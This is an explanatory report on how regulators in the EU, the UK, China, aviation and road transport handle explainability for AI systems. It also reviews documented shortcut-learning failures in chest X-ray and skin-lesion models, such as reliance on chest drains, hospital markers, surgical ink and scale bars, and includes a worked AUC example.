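Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, but in most cases this does not cover a diagnosis. As reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 86 AI Act Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, the article limits the right to decisions based on high-risk systems in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring. Medical devices are instead classed as high-risk through Annex I, which lists EU product laws. The European Commission's *Article 86*, its consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, has the same limit, so this year's amendments did not extend the right to devices.

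Software that decides which patients in an emergency department a doctor sees first may be an exception. Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients, and a product can belong to both annexes, so Article 86 might apply. It is less clear whether Article 86 would cover a program that moves suspected strokes up a radiologist's reading list.

Even then, the patient would learn little about the model. The hospital, not the software company, must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. It could comply by telling the patient that software flagged the scan as urgent and a radiologist then confirmed a bleed. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, says in a legal commentary that the explanation rights in the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, take precedence over Article 86. Those rights mostly concern decisions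 without meaningful human involvement, so a patient whose scan was also read by a radiologist would have difficulty using them. Article 86 is meant to inform the person affected, not to check a model before sale.

### The 2026 amendments

The AI Act's high-risk requirements do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to apply from 2 August 2027, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 August 2028, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Parliament approved the amendments in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council approved them on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

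Many products will stay outside the rules for longer. If a company lawfully sells at least one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. A pneumothorax detector that reaches the market in early 2028 could remain on sale for years with no Annex IV documentation. Systems for use by public authorities, which might include software for public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

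MedTech Europe, the trade association for European device makers, had wanted more than a delay. It had argued for a single route, with all the AI requirements in the device regulations. Its *AI Act deal lands* (2026) complains that industrial AI won an exemption and medical technology did not. Machinery got roughly the arrangement MedTech Europe wanted for devices. The European Parliament and Council left the MDR in Section A of Annex I, where the AI Act applies directly, but moved the machinery law to Section B, where only a few of the Act's provisions apply. They instructed the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery law.

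Device makers got a partial concession. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt legal acts specifying where companies can disregard particular AI Act requirements because a product law already protects people at least as well. It can limit the articles on technical documentation, transparency and human oversight, among others. The documentation duties overlap heavily with the MDR's and look like the easiest to remove. The duty to make outputs interpretable has no close counterpart in the MDR, so the Commission would find it harder to show that device law already covers it.

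### The proposal to revise the device rules

Which law governs medical AI is still undecided, because the Commission had already proposed a larger change. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports that the Commission's package of 16 December 2025 would move the device regulations into Section B. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) expects the EU to settle how the two sets of rules fit together mainly through the debate over this package.

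If devices moved to Section B, Annex IV and Articles 13 and 14 would no longer bind their makers directly, and those requirements would apply only to the extent that the EU wrote them into device law. Relaxed classification rules for certain devices could have a similar effect. *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, an industry column by Trevino, lists these rules among the package's main contents. Software that dropped to the lowest class would generally not need a notified body, and without that check it would no longer count as a high-risk device under the AI Act.

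Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the full Parliament planned to vote in December 2026. The member states adopted their own position on 8 December. TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing organisations, warns in *Medizinprodukte* that this position means fewer independent checks and weaker safety requirements for AI. Its members include notified bodies, which earn money from such checks, but the warning about AI is consistent with the direction of the reform. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a common text.

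### Britain's AI Airlock simulation

British device law has no requirement specific to explaining AI, but the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has explored what one might contain. Its AI Airlock is a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies and regulators work through problems with real products together. On 18 March 2025, the Airlock held an online simulation workshop on what different people need from an explanation. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* describes the discussion and states that it is not formal policy.

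The participants came from the MHRA, the National Health Service, NICE (which assesses treatments for the health service), universities and industry. They worked on OncoFlow, a real product that suggests cancer treatments. One of its models uses language models and hand-written rules to extract information from a patient's records, and another matches the patient to treatments in guidelines and clinical trials. OncoFlow does not interpret images, so the workshop's conclusions apply only partly to vision systems.

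In breakout sessions, the participants compared three ways of explaining such a product. An explainability statement is a plain written account of how the system works. "Model reasoning" sets out the steps from the patient's data to the recommendation, like a flowchart. Quantitative methods put a number on each input's influence. The example was SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs according to how much each contributed. A chart showed which words in a clinical report most affected what OncoFlow extracted.

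The workshop participants agreed that clinicians need explanations of individual recommendations, while regulators need an account of the system's overall behaviour. Some warned that too much detail can lower users' confidence and too little can lead to blind trust. The participants also thought that regulators are less able to predict an algorithm's failures without insight into how it works, which is close to the argument for mechanistic evidence.

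But the participants doubted that existing methods provide that insight. The MHRA says its earlier work found that explanation methods often add another layer of interpretation instead of showing how the model works. Participants made a similar point about SHAP and the related method LIME, which both rely on models that themselves need explaining. They suggested comparing several methods to see whether the results agree. Agreement is weak evidence, though, because two methods with similar assumptions can make the same mistake. The steps in "model reasoning" may also differ from the computation that produced the answer, and an X-ray classifier that outputs a single score has no such steps to show.

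Workshop participants proposed that the MHRA develop criteria for each group of users and perhaps endorse a template for explainability statements. They wanted companies to test explanation tools with the people who would use them, state what information a system leaves out, and publish model cards. They also liked displays that open with a summary and show more detail on request. The workshop collected opinions, and nobody tested whether any of the three approaches helped a clinician or a reviewer catch an error. Nearly all the recommendations concern information for users. Explainability statements would also describe a system's design, but none of the proposals requires experiments on a model's internal parts.

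BS/AAMI 34971, a British and American standard on risk management for machine learning, goes a little further. As the MHRA summarises it, an explanation of an algorithm should include the weight of each feature where possible. If a system is too opaque for a full explanation, the company should justify the opacity and reduce the risk in other ways. Feature weights could be informative for a program that uses blood pressure and cholesterol, but they would mean little for an X-ray network whose inputs are pixels. The network's maker would probably justify the opacity and point to the radiologist who checks the result.

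### China and the international principles

In its 2022 guideline for reviewing AI devices, China's device regulator requires a description of the design and information for users, but only encourages interpretability. The guideline distinguishes "white-box" algorithms, whose features people choose and can relate to medical knowledge, from "black-box" algorithms, whose features come from training and are hard to relate to it. It recommends combining data with medical knowledge in the design to make the algorithm easier to interpret. Companies should also analyse the factors that affect a black-box algorithm's performance and turn the results into restrictions and warnings in the instructions. As with the FDA's rule on confounders, that analysis would reveal a reliance on chest drains only if someone thought to include them.

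The FDA, the MHRA and Health Canada published ten principles of good machine learning practice in 2021, and an international forum of device regulators issued its own version in 2025. Two of the original ten touch on interpretability. One concerns how well people and the software perform together, including whether people can interpret the model's outputs. The other lists information users should receive, including the basis for the model's decisions "when available", so a company can leave out the basis for a decision if it doesn't know it. The principles are voluntary and concern information for users rather than the model's mechanism.

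### Aviation: separate explanations for engineers and pilots

Aviation has a stronger tradition of accounting for how software works. For the most critical functions, developers of conventional aircraft software must trace the code to written requirements, so that an inspector can ask why any part of it exists. Developers can't trace a neural network's weights this way, because the weights come from training. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with "learning assurance", a process in which developers justify the training data, the training procedure and the tests instead of each line of code. EASA has a separate set of objectives for explainability, which support this process.

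The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published the most detailed guidance on explainability in March 2024, in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning. The paper defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results, in enough detail and at the right time. It covers systems that assist a human or work in a team with one, and it separates explanations for engineers and investigators from those for pilots and other users.

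For the engineers, the developer first lists everyone besides the users who needs an explanation, such as the certification authority and accident investigators. The developer then sets out what each group needs and chooses methods to explain either the model as a whole or individual outputs. The system should indicate the level of confidence in its outputs, monitor whether its inputs stay within the conditions it was designed for, and record enough data for investigators to explain its behaviour after an incident.

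Pilots need a different kind of explanation because they may have only seconds to act. The developer must decide which outputs need explaining and present each explanation clearly, in suitable detail and at a useful moment. Pilots should be able to use it to judge whether a recommendation is appropriate. EASA does not suggest showing them a map of internal features, which would be useless in a cockpit.

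A landing system shows how the two kinds of explanation might work in practice. In 2020, EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean published a study of neural networks for aircraft, with visual landing guidance as the example. A camera on the aircraft photographs the ground ahead, and a network estimates whether a runway is in the picture and where its four corners are. Conventional software can then track the corners between images and calculate the aircraft's position relative to the runway.

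The network could still have learned a shortcut, such as finding runways by the taxiways beside them, and might then fail at an airfield with a different layout. Engineers could look for this by testing the network on unusual airfields or examining its internal features. The pilot might see the outline of the detected runway drawn over the camera image, with a warning when confidence is low. In clear daylight she can compare the outline with the view through the windscreen, and other instruments provide a check on the computed position. A radiologist has no comparable second measurement for a pneumothorax score. Like the lesion detectors in IDx-DR, the four corners give people an intermediate result to check, although the network that finds them remains opaque.

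In November 2025 EASA turned this work into its first formal rulemaking proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, and took comments until February 2026. The proposal sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and acceptable means of compliance, which are methods that EASA recognises in advance. A company can propose other methods if it shows that they meet the same requirements. The AI Act applies to aircraft only through such aviation rules. In this year's amendments, the European Parliament and Council widened the set of aviation provisions under which the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account.

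EASA's objectives come closer than any of the medical rules to requiring an account of mechanism, because the developer must find out what engineers and investigators need to know about the model and supply that information. The developer still chooses the method. A company could submit an activation-patching study of its runway detector, or submit saliency maps and argue that these are enough. The text clearly requires a description of design and information for users, but it requires an account of internal mechanism only if the developer's own analysis shows a need for one.

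### Road vehicles

Camera-based driving systems make safety-critical decisions many times a second, but the rules for them cover explanation less than the aviation proposals do. Much of the world, including the EU, the United Kingdom and Japan, uses UN regulations, under which a government authority approves each type of vehicle before sale.

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without constant supervision by the driver. The manufacturer must give the authority a documentation package that explains the system's functions and control strategies, lists its inputs and outputs, and describes how it stays safe when something fails. The manufacturer can keep more detailed engineering material, but it is open to inspection by assessors, who also test the car on a track and on the road. A control strategy is a rule such as "slow down when the vehicle ahead is closer than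 the safe distance", which the manufacturer can explain fully without knowing how its network recognises a vehicle in the camera image.

Regulation 171 applies to systems that steer and brake while the driver stays responsible. It has similar requirements for design documentation and testing, but focuses more on the driver. The car must check that the driver is paying attention, and the manufacturer must tell the driver, without exaggerating, what the system can and cannot do. The UN's broader rules for fully automated driving require a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. A manufacturer could include mechanistic evidence in that argument but does not have to.

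The United States requires less before sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve them in advance. When a standard covers a function that cameras can perform, it sets a performance test. The automatic braking standard that NHTSA adopted in 2024 requires cars to avoid hitting a stopped or slower vehicle at up to 62 miles per hour, to brake for pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and to warn the driver when the system malfunctions. Manufacturers can use cameras, radar or both, and do not have to describe how the software recognises a pedestrian.

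These tests have an advantage over most medical ones, because there is no dispute about whether the car hit the dummy. They can still miss shortcuts, since a network might recognise the standard test dummy more easily than a person in a wheelchair. NHTSA relies on crash reports and defect investigations to find such failures. Companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance, and the agency can demand engineering records when it investigates a possible defect. Any federal examination of how a driving model works is therefore likely to begin after the cars are on the road.

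## Which shortcut failures escaped testing or review?

The best-documented shortcut failures come from research models that no regulator reviewed. These failures show that neural networks easily learn shortcuts that good test scores can hide, but not that a regulator would have cleared the models. There is much less evidence about products on sale. Two experiments on skin-lesion software sold in Europe found that it mistook many harmless moles for melanoma when the picture contained surgical ink or a scale bar. Manufacturers have also recalled dozens of AI devices, and some marketed programs raise many false alarms in hospital studies, but the published records seldom establish whether a shortcut was the cause.

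### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether X-ray models work at hospitals that supplied none of their training data. They knew of no earlier study that had done this. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, then tested each on images held out of training. The table gives the AUCs.

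| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals' images had by far the highest AUC on the combined test images, at 0.931. But on either hospital's images alone, it did about as well as a network trained only on that hospital's images. Its advantage on the combined images came largely from recognising which hospital had taken each X-ray. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images, so the hospital was a good predictor of the label whatever the lungs looked like. When Zech and colleagues ranked the combined images by hospital alone, the AUC was 0.861.

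To test whether the network used the hospital as a clue, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only how they divided the pneumonia cases between the two hospitals. With a rate of 5% at both, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, its score rose to 0.899 on new images from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 on the Indiana images. This is strong evidence that the network used the hospital as a clue, although the Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the images from there were of patients with pneumonia.

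A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have helped much, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence. Within Mount Sinai, a network also distinguished emergency patients from ward patients without error. The researchers noticed only after looking through the images by hand that the two departments used scanners from different makers and that the hospital stored the emergency images in inverted colours.

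Shortcuts may not explain all of the drop between hospitals. Mount Sinai X-rays were labeled positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other sources used. Two of the five comparisons between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals showed no significant drop. The network trained on both sources still had the highest score in Indiana, so the main problem was that testing it on data from familiar hospitals overestimated how well it would perform elsewhere. A company following the FDA's current advice to test at several outside sites would probably have discovered this before applying for clearance.

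### COVID-19 and the edges of the picture

Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a model to find out what it had learned. Like the earlier groups, they took their positive and negative images from different sources. The 408 positive X-rays came from a public collection of images from scientific papers and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from the NIH. Any visible difference between the collections, such as the style of lettering, would therefore predict the diagnosis perfectly.

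They also assembled a second, seemingly better dataset from one region of Spain. It combined 96,270 X-rays from a single hospital, all negative, with 1,596 from a COVID-19 collection covering several hospitals. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. The AUC was above 0.99 on new images from the same dataset but between 0.70 and 0.76 on the other, a loss of about half the advantage over guessing. Simpler networks showed the same gap. The gap also appeared when images counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so it is unlikely to have arisen merely because some infected patients had normal-looking lungs.

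To find the cause, DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps, which sometimes highlighted the lungs but also highlighted left-right markers, the edges of the image and the diaphragm, which radiologists don't normally use to assess COVID-19. They also trained a generative network to turn negative X-rays into convincing COVID-19 X-rays and back again. The network changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as a doctor would expect, but it also often added or removed markers and altered the edges of the image.

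Finally, they edited X-rays by hand. They swapped the left-right markers between a COVID-negative X-ray and a COVID-positive one. The estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50% for the negative X-ray, and fell only to about 99% for the positive one. At most four of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect on either image. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the picture, where shoulders usually appeared in the COVID-19 images, also raised the estimated probability.

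DeGrave and colleagues concluded that explainable AI should be "a prerequisite to clinical deployment", which is close to a mandatory rule. Their study only partly supports that conclusion. They first found signs of a problem by testing on unfamiliar data, then used saliency maps and generated images to identify possible shortcuts. They confirmed these with hand-edited X-rays, using only the model's inputs and outputs, and did not trace any internal circuit. But they also argue that testing on unfamiliar data is not enough, because patients' positioning differed in similar ways in both datasets, so some of the remaining performance on unfamiliar images may also have come from shortcuts.

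These models also probably never affected patients. ITN, a trade publication on medical imaging, reports that several hospitals had deployed one of them, COVID-Net, but that it was unclear whether they used it for care or only for research. DeGrave told ITN that clinical use was probably "rare or nonexistent", since doctors could use laboratory tests instead.

The datasets were also unusually bad. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that each detect one kind of shortcut, such as a difference in sharpness between the positive and negative images. They detected shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an open collection made by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. A regulator who asked where the positive and negative images came from would have had good reason to reject a product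 trained on the web collection and the NIH images, without any evidence about the model itself. The Spanish dataset would have been harder to fault, but the networks trained on it failed in the same way.

### Chest drains

Zech and colleagues also warned in 2018 that a model for detecting pneumothorax (collapsed lung) might rely on chest drains, a shortcut that exists at every hospital. A year later, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues showed how well an average performance score could hide this reliance. They used a public copy of a well-known network that Zech had trained on the NIH images. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it had missed had no drain. He then recorded whether each pneumothorax image in the test set showed a drain.

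The network's overall AUC for pneumothorax (collapsed lung) was 0.87, which matched published results. It was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. About 80% of the test images with a collapsed lung had a drain, so the overall AUC mostly reflected these easier, less urgent cases. When the network flagged a collapse, it was right 90% of the time in the group with drains and 60% in the group without. The failure could be found in the original test images, without data from another hospital.

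The researchers also tried to find the two groups automatically, using a standard program to cluster the pneumothorax images by the network's internal activity. In the cluster with many errors, 17% of the images showed a drain, compared with 84% in the cluster with few errors. An analyst comparing the two might well have spotted the difference. The method used the internal activity only to sort images and did not explain how the network reached its scores. It also failed to separate the important groups in a collection of bone X-rays.

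A performance gap between patients with and without drains doesn't prove that the model uses the drain. Doctors tend to leave small collapses undrained, and these are harder to see. The labels for undrained patients may also contain more mistakes. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern, with no shortcut involved, in a hip-fracture model with an AUC of 0.994. The model caught 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90% of the subtle ones.

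Later work makes these innocent explanations less likely for drains. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* (2022) tested CheXNet, the network Zech had copied, on collapsed lungs grouped by size. The network performed poorly on undrained collapses of every size and notably better when drains were present. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that pneumothorax models trained on two public datasets gave higher scores to X-rays with a drain whether or not the patient had a collapsed lung, and the size of the collapse cannot explain the higher scores in patients without one.

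The problem persists in models newer than the 2019 networks. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models trained to match X-rays with written reports, and all six did worse on pneumothorax cases without a drain. But the gap may be smaller in some of them. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* reports AUCs of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without for classifiers built on one of the six, a difference of 0.028.

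Even that small gap is uncertain, because another network had supplied the drain labels for patients without a collapsed lung. The researchers checked five images by eye and found a drain in three that the network had labelled as having none. The network also labelled 46% of the test X-rays without a collapse as showing a drain, which seems high. Errors like these mix the two groups and could hide a larger difference.

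### Imaging foundation models

A shortcut in a foundation model could pass into every product built on it. Research from 2025 and 2026 gives reasons to worry about this, but much of it shows only that the models contain irrelevant information.

*Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026) examines foundation models for brain MRI on 17 public datasets and attributes their failures on unfamiliar data to the way they encode each dataset's images. But *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) found information about a scan's source even in brain-scan networks that had not yet been trained. So if an auditor can tell from a model's internal activity which hospital took a scan, that does not show that training taught the model to recognise hospitals, let alone that its diagnoses depend on them. Sites can also differ in the patients they recruited, and a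 good model might properly use those differences.

*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, describes an experiment by Zhang that tested for such dependence in UNI, a foundation model for microscope slides of tissue. A classifier could initially identify the source hospital from UNI's features with an AUC of 0.948. After Zhang filtered the features to remove that information, the hospital AUC fell to 0.579, not far above chance, while the AUC for detecting disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. UNI's features had contained a strong signal about the hospital, but the disease classifier performed nearly as well without it. If the disease AUC had also collapsed, that would have been evidence of a shortcut.

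Many X-ray models learn to detect a dozen or more conditions at once. Some of these conditions often occur together, so a model might raise its score for one disease because it has detected another. To check for this, *RoentMod* (2025) uses a generative model to change one finding in an X-ray and measures how the scores for the others change. The results suggest that leading models of this type may use such shortcuts. However, an edit can accidentally change other parts of the image, so the method depends on how realistic and precise the edited images are.

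*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that some models that answer questions about images in words do well on average but fail badly at particular diagnoses. It repeats its main test on images in which a radiologist had outlined each pneumothorax, which reduces the chance that bad labels caused the result. The finding resembles the hidden failure on patients without chest drains, but it doesn't show that the models used a shortcut, because a model can also fail at a diagnosis it never learned to make.

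### Skin-lesion software on sale in Europe

No regulator had cleared any of the models above. The main evidence of a documented weakness in a product already on the market comes from dermatology. Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with violet surgical ink before removing it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler et al., 2019) tested whether the ink affected a network approved as a medical device in Europe. The network had been trained on more than 120,000 magnified photographs of skin lesions.

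The researchers photographed 130 lesions (107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas) before and after drawing on the surrounding skin. Both pictures showed the same lesion, so any change in the result had to come from the ink or from small differences between the photographs. They then made a third set by cropping the ink out of the marked pictures.

Without ink, the network flagged 17 of the 107 harmless moles as melanoma, a specificity of 84.1%. With ink, it flagged 58, and specificity fell to 45.8%. In the cropped pictures, it flagged only three. Sensitivity was 95.7% without ink and 100% in the other two sets. The ink did not cause the network to miss melanomas, so the danger in practice would be needless worry and surgery.

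The AUC fell from 0.969 to 0.922, a much smaller drop than the one in specificity. The ink raised the scores of both harmless moles and melanomas. The network therefore still ranked most melanomas above most harmless moles, but many more harmless moles crossed the threshold for an alarm. A manufacturer that reported only the AUC on marked pictures would have made a serious problem look minor.

Heat maps linked the extra false alarms to the ink. Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink appeared more often around melanomas than around harmless moles in the training pictures, which would make it a typical shortcut. They did not prove this, and the network might instead have reacted to the ink as something unfamiliar. The result for a patient is the same either way, but the remedies differ. A manufacturer could address a learned association by rebalancing the training pictures, whereas a network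 that handles unfamiliar objects poorly might make the same error with a different object.

Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, found a second problem of this kind. They tested Moleanalyzer-pro, a commercial program from the German company FotoFinder, trained on more than 150,000 images. The test again used 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, but this time the researchers digitally added scale bars, the small rulers that some cameras put in the picture, in six styles from different manufacturers.

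Without a scale bar, the program's specificity was 87.9%. Four of the six scale bar styles reduced it to between 0% and 43.9%, so with the worst one the program classified every harmless mole as a melanoma. With one style, the AUC was 0.520, little better than chance. None of the styles changed sensitivity significantly. Two of the six did not significantly worsen the program's performance, which suggests that it was responding to particular visual details of the bars and not simply to their presence.

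These experiments come closer than any of the research models to showing a shortcut that escaped review, because the products were on sale, the researchers changed one thing at a time, and the effects were large. Neither experiment shows what the manufacturer or its reviewers knew beforehand. A company may have told users to keep ink and scale bars out of the picture, as both research teams recommended, in which case the product failed only outside its approved use. A reviewer could have asked for these experiments without asking for a mechanistic explanation, since they needed nothing more advanced than a marker pen and image-editing software.

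### Marketed devices that err for unknown reasons

Poor results in hospitals are easier to find than proof that a shortcut caused them. *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application* tested AI-Rad Companion, a chest X-ray program from Siemens Healthineers, on patients of whom 2% had a collapsed lung. At its most sensitive setting, the program found 70% of the collapsed lungs, the same share as the radiologists' written reports. But 77% of its alarms for collapsed lungs were false, compared with 22% of the radiologists' positive reports.

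A shortcut could produce such a result, but so could the rarity of collapsed lungs. Among 1,000 patients with these characteristics, 20 would have a collapsed lung, and the program would find 14 of them. Its specificity was 95%, so it would also flag about 49 of the 980 patients without one. More than three-quarters of its alarms would be false, even if it looked only at the lungs. The overall sensitivity of 70% also doesn't show which collapses the program missed. They could have been the smallest ones, the undrained ones or a mixture.

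Studies of this kind also tend to cover one program at one hospital. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (2026), for instance, tested a single company's software on Japanese patients who were lying down. The researchers included only patients who had also had a CT scan, so they could confirm who had a pneumothorax, and they acknowledge that this probably selected the more severe cases. The software may therefore perform better or worse in everyday use than it did in the study.

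Recalls cover the whole market but give less detail about each product. In a recall, a company corrects or withdraws a device, though for software this may mean only an update. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

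The manufacturers attributed 109 of the 182 recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors. That category could include shortcut failures, but also programming mistakes, wrongly scaled measurements or results attached to the wrong patient. Not all of the devices read images, and some recalls concerned physical or biochemical hazards. Lee and colleagues sorted the causes into five broad groups, none of which distinguishes models that learned the wrong thing from ordinary software failures.

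Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall compared with devices that reported it, after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and year of clearance. They suggest that the FDA require prospective studies, or grant clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data. Both proposals concern tests on patients, not how the model works. According to Healthcare Brew (2025), a spokesperson for the US health department said that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

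A newer study gives weaker support for the link between clinical evidence and recalls. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices until August 2024, by which time companies had recalled 43 (4.8%). They estimated that devices with missing information about clinical studies were recalled at 1.39 times the rate of devices with published studies. The plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are also compatible with no difference.

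Ren and colleagues found that recalls were most often triggered by problems with how people used the devices. For example, a clinic might run a program on patients or images that the company never intended it for. Better instructions or training could prevent many of these failures, and an account of the model's internal features would usually add little. The finding is consistent with the large number of diagnostic errors in the earlier study, since a device used on the wrong kind of image may well give a wrong diagnosis. The difference between the two studies shows how much the apparent cause of a recall depends on the categories researchers choose.

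### Why the record on cleared devices is so thin

Lunde counted 1,059 radiology products among the AI devices the FDA had authorised by December 2025. For nearly all of them, outsiders have no practical way to look for a shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues could study chest drains because the X-rays and a copy of the network were public. A commercial model is usually a trade secret, and a hospital that buys one may be able to run it on its own patients but not inspect its weights. Few buyers could even produce heat maps like those in the surgical-ink study, because they required calculations inside the network.

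Outsiders can test a product without its weights if they have suitable images, but those are scarce too. Public X-ray collections rarely record whether a patient had a drain. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (2021) notes that such limited labels prevent researchers from identifying confounders and measuring their effects. For its own test collection of 6,434 X-rays, radiologists recorded the size and position of each collapse and any drain. A hospital that wanted to check its pneumothorax software would have to do similar work.

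The FDA's public summaries rarely supply the missing information. Lee and colleagues relied on these summaries to decide whether a company had validated its device, so "no reported validation" could mean either that the company ran no clinical test or that the summary omitted it. Readers also can't learn from a single overall sensitivity how the software performs on undrained patients, even if the company measured this and showed the FDA.

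These gaps weaken arguments on both sides. Supporters of mechanistic evidence can cite few cleared devices that harmed patients through shortcuts. But opponents cannot take this as proof that current reviews catch the problem, because hardly anyone is in a position to document more cases.

Incident reports describe single events, so they are poorly suited to revealing shortcut failures. If the software misses an untreated collapsed lung, a doctor can report the missed diagnosis and the company can confirm that the program gave a low score. Neither would learn from that one patient that the program missed it because there was no drain. Someone would have to collect many such errors and compare patients with and without drains, as the radiologist did with the NIH images.

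## Why do validation studies miss shortcuts, and which tests of behaviour find them?

A validation study misses a shortcut when the shortcut predicts the label as well in the test images as it did in the training images. A model that detects chest drains can then score as well as one that relies on the appearance of the lungs, and adding more images of the same kind only makes the misleading score more precise. Testers can reveal the shortcut by comparing the model's results across groups of patients or by altering the images. The case for requiring evidence about a model's internals depends on which shortcuts these easier tests miss.

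### A worked example

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 chest X-rays, 200 of them showing a collapsed lung. As in the earlier drain-only example, 80% of the patients with a collapse have a drain, and so do 5% of the others. One model responds only to drains. A second model uses only the appearance of the lungs, and it detects 80% of collapses and raises a false alarm for 5% of the other patients.

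| Patients | Number | Flagged by the drain detector | Flagged by the lung reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse, drain | 160 | 160 | 128 |
| Collapse, no drain | 40 | 0 | 32 |
| No collapse, drain | 40 | 40 | 2 |
| No collapse, no drain | 760 | 0 | 38 |

Each model flags 200 patients and is right about 160 of them, so each has a sensitivity of 80% (160 of 200) and a specificity of 95% (760 of 800). If the models answer only yes or no, their AUCs are equal too, with ties counting as half:

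AUC = 0.80 × 0.95 + ½ × (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.95) = 0.875

A reviewer who saw only these totals could not tell the models apart, yet the drain detector misses every untreated collapse. Training on images with the same proportions has the same weakness, because the rule "a drain means a collapse" is right for 920 of 1,000 images and a drain is easier to see than the faint edge of a small collapse.

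Testing at a new hospital may not help. If a share p of patients with a collapse have a drain, and a share q of the others do, the drain detector's AUC is

AUC = ½ + (p − q)/2

The formula doesn't include the scanner, the patients' ages or how common collapsed lungs are. The AUC will therefore be 0.875 again at any hospital that treats its patients the same way, even if the developers have never seen its images. It falls only where practice differs. For example, it would be 0.675 if only 40% of patients with a collapse had a drain by the time of the X-ray.

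Splitting the positive cases by drain reveals the fault. Against the same 800 patients without a collapse, the drain detector has an AUC of 0.975 for the 160 patients with drains and 0.475, slightly worse than guessing, for the 40 without drains. The overall AUC is the average of the two, weighted by the number of positive cases (0.8 × 0.975 + 0.2 × 0.475 = 0.875), so the failure is harder to see when a larger share of those cases have drains. The 80% share used here is invented but realistic. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) cites a dataset in which more than 70% of pneumothorax cases had chest tubes, and a 13.2% drop in sensitivity on images without them.

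### External validation and subgroup analysis

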